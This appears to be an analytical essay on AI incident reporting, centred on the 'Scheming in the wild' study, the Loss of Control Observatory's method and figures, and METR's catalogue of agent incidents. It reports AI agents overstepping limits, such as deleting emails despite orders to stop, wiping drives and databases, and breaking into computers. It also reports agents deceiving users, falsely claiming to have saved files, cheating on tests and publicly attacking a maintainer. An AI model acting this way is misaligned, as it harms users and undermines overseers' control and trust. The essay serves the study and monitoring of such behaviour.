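Shaffer Shane raised different objections in his later work. In *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British non-profit, he urged the British government to learn of new AI harms through formal reporting, "not through the news", as authorities do in aviation and medicine.

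Shaffer Shane recommended that the government start reporting failures in its own use of AI and ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. He also wanted the technology department to build the capacity to investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot incident database, so he evidently did not object to databases as such. He relied on the news himself to show the size of the problem, opening the report with a count of more than 10,000 incidents "recorded by news outlets" since 2014.

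Shaffer Shane explicitly criticised existing databases two years later. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) calls the AIID and AIM "extremely valuable" but poorly suited to monitoring AI systems that covertly pursue goals their users did not intend. They draw on news coverage, which favours novel, emotive or deadly events, so technical failures that kill nobody tend to go unrecorded. Reports can also take days, weeks or even months to appear in the databases, while a government facing an emergency may need information within hours or minutes.

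Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that the AIID captured "only a small fraction" of the 698 cases they identified from posts on X over five months. They don't give the size of that fraction, and their appendices include no comparison of the cases with the AIID.

The claim is still believable. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new AIID incidents of all kinds between November 2025 and January 2026. At that rate, editors would add about 180 in five months. Even if every one matched a case in the study, the AIID would have held only about a quarter of the study's 698 cases. This ceiling is rough because editors often add incidents long after they happen. The true share was probably far lower, since the AIID also covers deepfakes, car crashes and much else.

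A low share is not necessarily a fault, because the AIID requires at least an alleged near harm and not all of the 698 cases would qualify. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also say that the gap does not mean the databases have failed.

### Do they fit the 2023 argument?

The complaint about news bias in incident databases fits Shaffer Shane's idea of "networked trouble" well. If a harm becomes an incident only when people can make others care about it, the databases will miss harms that make dull stories. Formal reporting could also reach systems that the public cannot test. The 2024 report gives the example of government software that wrongly withdraws someone's benefits, which no outsider could expose by posting a pair of pictures.

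But the meaning of "incident" has changed. In the 2023 commentary, a failure became an incident only once it troubled someone. In the later work, incidents happen whether or not anyone notices, and the difficulty is finding them in time. The 2026 paper, which is about "detecting" incidents, neither cites the commentary nor explains the change. The simplest explanation is that he was asking a different question, since the commentary is about how the public gains influence over AI and the later work is about how governments get warnings.

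A harder conflict concerns blame. Networked trouble works by making a company look bad, whereas McGregor argues that safety reporting needs a "blameless" culture, in which people admit failures because they do not expect punishment. He says companies already hesitate to document harms because plaintiffs could use the records in court. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* similarly argues that systems aimed at both learning and accountability are rare, because a company that expects a fine has little reason to report voluntarily.

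The same study suggests that governments might need separate systems, such as one for sharing information voluntarily and another for citizens to report harms and prompt audits. The citizens' system would be the closest formal equivalent to networked trouble. The three next steps Shaffer Shane recommended in 2024 do not include such a system.

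## The Loss of Control Observatory: counting incidents from posts on X

In late 2024, between the commentary and the scheming study, Shaffer Shane helped run an open call for screenshots. He signed it with the media theorist Joanna Zylinska and with Axel Meunier and Jonathan Gray, two of the three people who proposed the term "algorithm trouble". In the announcement, Public Data Lab's *troubling AI*, they asked people to send in a screenshot of an interaction with AI that troubled them, with a few words about why it troubled them and how they got it.

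The organisers let contributors decide what was troubling, and gave examples ranging from racist search results to swearing chatbots. They wanted to see whether screenshots could help people turn private worries about AI into shared ones. They also wrote that screenshots have a "social life" because people pass them around for social and political reasons, which is close to the 2023 commentary's account of inscriptions.

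*Scheming in the wild* grew partly out of this work. In it, Shaffer Shane and colleagues thank Gray, Zylinska and Meunier for helping to develop "a screenshot-based approach to monitoring concerning interactions with AI". They still rely on screenshots, but they use software to search X for suitable posts instead of asking people to send them in, and a language model to assess whether a screenshot shows a problem. The study was the prototype for the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute.

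### How a post becomes an incident

Scheming in the strict sense is both covert and contrary to what users or developers intended. The study also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may have only one of these features, so an agent that openly disobeys a single instruction can qualify.

The researchers began with a keyword search. A post had to mention AI and include an image or a link to a shared chat. It also had to contain either a word or phrase associated with scheming, such as "sabotage", "gaslight" or "without asking", or an expression of alarm, such as "yikes", "skynet" or a skull emoji. The search collected 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

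A cheap language model then screened the posts. It was instructed to keep anything doubtful but still removed 94.6%, leaving 183,420 posts that the study calls incident reports.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, read these posts with their images and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. To score 5, a post had to include a transcript or screenshot that was more likely to show scheming-related behaviour than an ordinary mistake, though the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. A 9 required unambiguous, verifiable evidence of something serious. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.

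Many of those posts described the same events, so the researchers merged the duplicates. Software grouped posts whose summaries used similar language. It then joined groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording overlapped enough. Finally, every group of three or more posts was reviewed. The study calls this review manual, although Claude Opus 4.6 appears in its list of software as the tool used for it. This left 698 incidents.

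Only one incident scored 8, the highest score given. An AI agent had submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which had not explicitly asked for anything like this. Shambaugh wrote about the episode on his blog, and the Observatory counted six X posts about it as one incident.

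There were some visible mistakes in the merging. The review counted five posts about Replit, a coding service, as five separate incidents. By the study's descriptions, one is a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another is a follow-up to a wiped codebase also on the list, and a third is a round-up of blunders by several companies' agents. The deleted database also seems to be the one Fortune reported in July 2025, three months before the study period. A few errors like these hardly affect the total, but they mean that an incident's date is when somebody posted about it, which may be long after it happened.

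### How far to trust the scores

To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of nine language models. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77.

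That result is respectable, but the model did not necessarily outperform the humans. A consensus of two people is more consistent than either person alone, so it is easier to match. The researchers also deliberately chose posts that showed the behaviours they wanted and posts that clearly did not, which left fewer of the borderline cases that are hard to score.

The published trend counts every incident that scored 5 or higher. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter model would have removed most of the total. According to the prompt, scores of 7 to 9 are the ones that should reliably indicate trends, but only 30 incidents scored that high.

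If the model wrongly passed one in every 400 of the 183,420 reports, it would produce about 460 false positives, roughly half of the 895 posts it accepted. A check on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low.

### A fivefold rise, and a fall

The study's best-known result is the rise in the number of incidents it found, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening increased only by a factor of 1.7, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI by 1.3. If people had simply been talking more about misbehaving AI, all three figures should have risen at roughly the same rate.

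Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not determine the cause. Companies released several more capable models during those months, more people began using agents that act on their own, and users may have changed what they post. The models may also have become more prone to misbehaving. The researchers call for further work on these explanations.

The Centre has since reported higher numbers. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese account of the Centre's 28 August report. By 9 August the total had reached 1,664. For comparison, Atherton counted 148 new entries of all kinds in the AI Incident Database from May through July.

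News outlets reported that incidents nearly doubled in July, which is true but somewhat misleading. July's 306 incidents come to 9.9 a day, almost exactly the rate in the last month of the original study (10.0). June's rate was only 5.3 a day, so the count must have roughly halved during the spring before it recovered. The record is 11.3 incidents a day, in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Incidents have therefore grown much more slowly than the roughly 47% a month implied by the study's trend line.

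Most of the newer cases caused no significant harm, but a growing share involved more serious deception, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). Some agents reportedly imitated their users' writing to give themselves permission. The observatory wants AI companies to disclose serious incidents and governments to have emergency powers to temporarily restrict an AI service.

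### The method read through the 2023 commentary

The study does not discuss networked trouble, so this comparison is an interpretation, but some of the older idea clearly survives. The researchers say they chose X partly because the Replit case became widely known there and "forced an update to Replit's AI agent", which makes it an incident in the full 2023 sense. The study also requires an inscription, in the form of a transcript, and a post without one should score 0 however alarming its claim.

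The treatment of people's distress, which was part of what "trouble" meant in the earlier work, is more surprising. The observatory's search terms include expressions of distress like "terrifying" and "wtf", but the scoring prompt tells the model to ignore them: "Score the behaviour, not the reaction."

Jokes, memes and jailbreaks normally score 0, although the 2023 commentary treated all three as ways of making trouble. Excluding them makes sense for the study's purpose, since a chatbot's misbehaviour after an hour of coaxing is weak evidence of what it does unprompted. But it leaves out most of the deliberate troublemaking that the commentary was about.

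The study's method also loses information about how stories circulate. In February 2026 an agent built with OpenClaw, a free tool for making AI agents, deleted or archived hundreds of emails from a user's inbox while she repeatedly told it to stop. The study found 112 high-scoring posts about this case, an eighth of all 895, and counted them as one incident. This is the right way to count events, but the 111 discarded posts would be the most valuable part of the data for the commentary's questions, because they show how one person's bad experience became a public issue. The researchers also remove usernames to protect people's privacy, which makes it harder to trace who started a story and who passed it on.

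Shaffer Shane based his account of what an AI incident is on Arcieri's cropping test, but the study's search would probably miss Arcieri's post because "algorithm" is not among its AI terms. If the search did find the post, it would almost certainly score 0 or 1, because it contains no chat log, the behaviour came from a deliberate test, and Twitter's software did not conceal anything or disobey anyone. That low score would be correct by the study's standards.

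In one respect the observatory now makes networked trouble of its own. The Centre shared its July figures with The Guardian, news sites in Pakistan and China repeated them, and the OECD's monitor filed the story as an incident. The Centre's demands for disclosure and emergency powers spread with the figures. Anyone could test how Twitter cropped photographs by uploading two faces, but readers can't easily check the observatory's monthly total, because repeating the count would take access to millions of posts and a capable model to read them.

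### Objections and replies

The most basic objection to the study is that its 698 cases cannot yield a rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many times people used these systems without incident. If people used agents five times as much in March as in October, incidents would rise fivefold even if the agents behaved no worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept this, but reply that the cases still prove that certain behaviours occur outside the laboratory, and that changes in the count can show where to look. The first reply is strong, because a single authentic case is enough to prove that a behaviour occurs. The second depends on people reporting incidents in much the same way from month to month.

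The researchers address changes in reporting habits by comparing the growth in incidents with the 1.7-fold rise in posts. This comparison accounts for a general increase in discussion but not for a change in the kind of evidence people post. Coding agents produce written logs of what they did, and screenshots of those logs are good evidence. As more people use such agents, the share of complaints with good evidence should rise even if the agents behave no worse. The study does allow for this possibility.

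It also argues that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than its count, because many users don't post on X and many professionals can't share their work. Later events support this. In *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, Parekh (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour.

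Screenshots are also easy to fake. The scoring prompt marks down promotional posts and implausible evidence, and the researchers compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report side effects of medicines. Not every report can be verified, but a cluster of them is worth investigating. The researchers prefer links to shared chats, which they say users cannot doctor. But those links come from chatbot conversations, and many of the most worrying cases involve agents working elsewhere, where a screenshot is often the only evidence.

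Telling a scheme from a malfunction is harder still. The prompt tells the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and the study calls the line between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal "inherently blurred". In one case, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and the tool erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. The study says the tool misinterpreted the instruction, which sounds like an ordinary error, but still counts the case among the 698.

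Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues had already raised a similar objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI scheming to earlier attempts to teach apes language, which relied too much on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in animals. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite that paper as a reason to look beyond artificial experiments. Posts on X avoid artificial settings, but they are also anecdotes, and the people posting often describe the software in human terms.

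The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) combined several of these complaints in *AI Reality Check*, a podcast episode from 2 April that responded to a Guardian article about the study. He attributed the rise mostly to home-made OpenClaw agents with few safeguards and the viral tweets that followed. He also argued that language models do not plot, because they "finish stories" by repeatedly guessing the next word. According to *Can AI “Scheme”?*, Summify's digest of the episode, he concluded that the deleted emails and the attack on Shambaugh show the models' limits rather than malice.

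Newport is probably right that OpenClaw contributed to the rise, and the study lists the tool's release among the possible causes. His point about viral tweets is weaker, since the study had already merged the 112 posts about the inbox into one incident. A famous case could still encourage other people to post their own, and merging would not correct for that. The problem is also not limited to home-made agents, since the study's examples include commercial products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In a later essay, *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport himself describes how systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers.

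His argument about stories matters less than it seems to, because the study defines scheming by what a system does and conceals, and it does not claim that the system feels malice. An agent that keeps deleting email after its owner has told it to stop is out of her control, whether or not it has anything that could be called a plan.

The vocabulary does make the misunderstanding more likely, however. Satyen K. Bordoloi, a columnist for the Indian site Sify, complained that the study relied on its language to make a case that its data should have made. The same 698 cases are "scheming-related incidents" in the text and "AI misalignment incidents" in the charts, and the observatory now calls such cases "loss of control". Each label suggests something different, and "loss of control" is too strong a term for a coding assistant falsely saying it has saved a file.

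### A smaller catalogue

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists just 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents published by Anthropic or OpenAI.

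METR grades each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. The grades depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Posts on X could hardly support that conclusion, because a screenshot shows only the part of the record that a user saw and chose to share.

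METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included only the most interesting in its catalogue, after a quick review, so the total of 44 can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. Like the observatory, METR relies on a Claude model for part of the grading. It also depends largely on what companies choose to publish, much as the observatory depends on what users post, and it says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that the companies missed or did not report.
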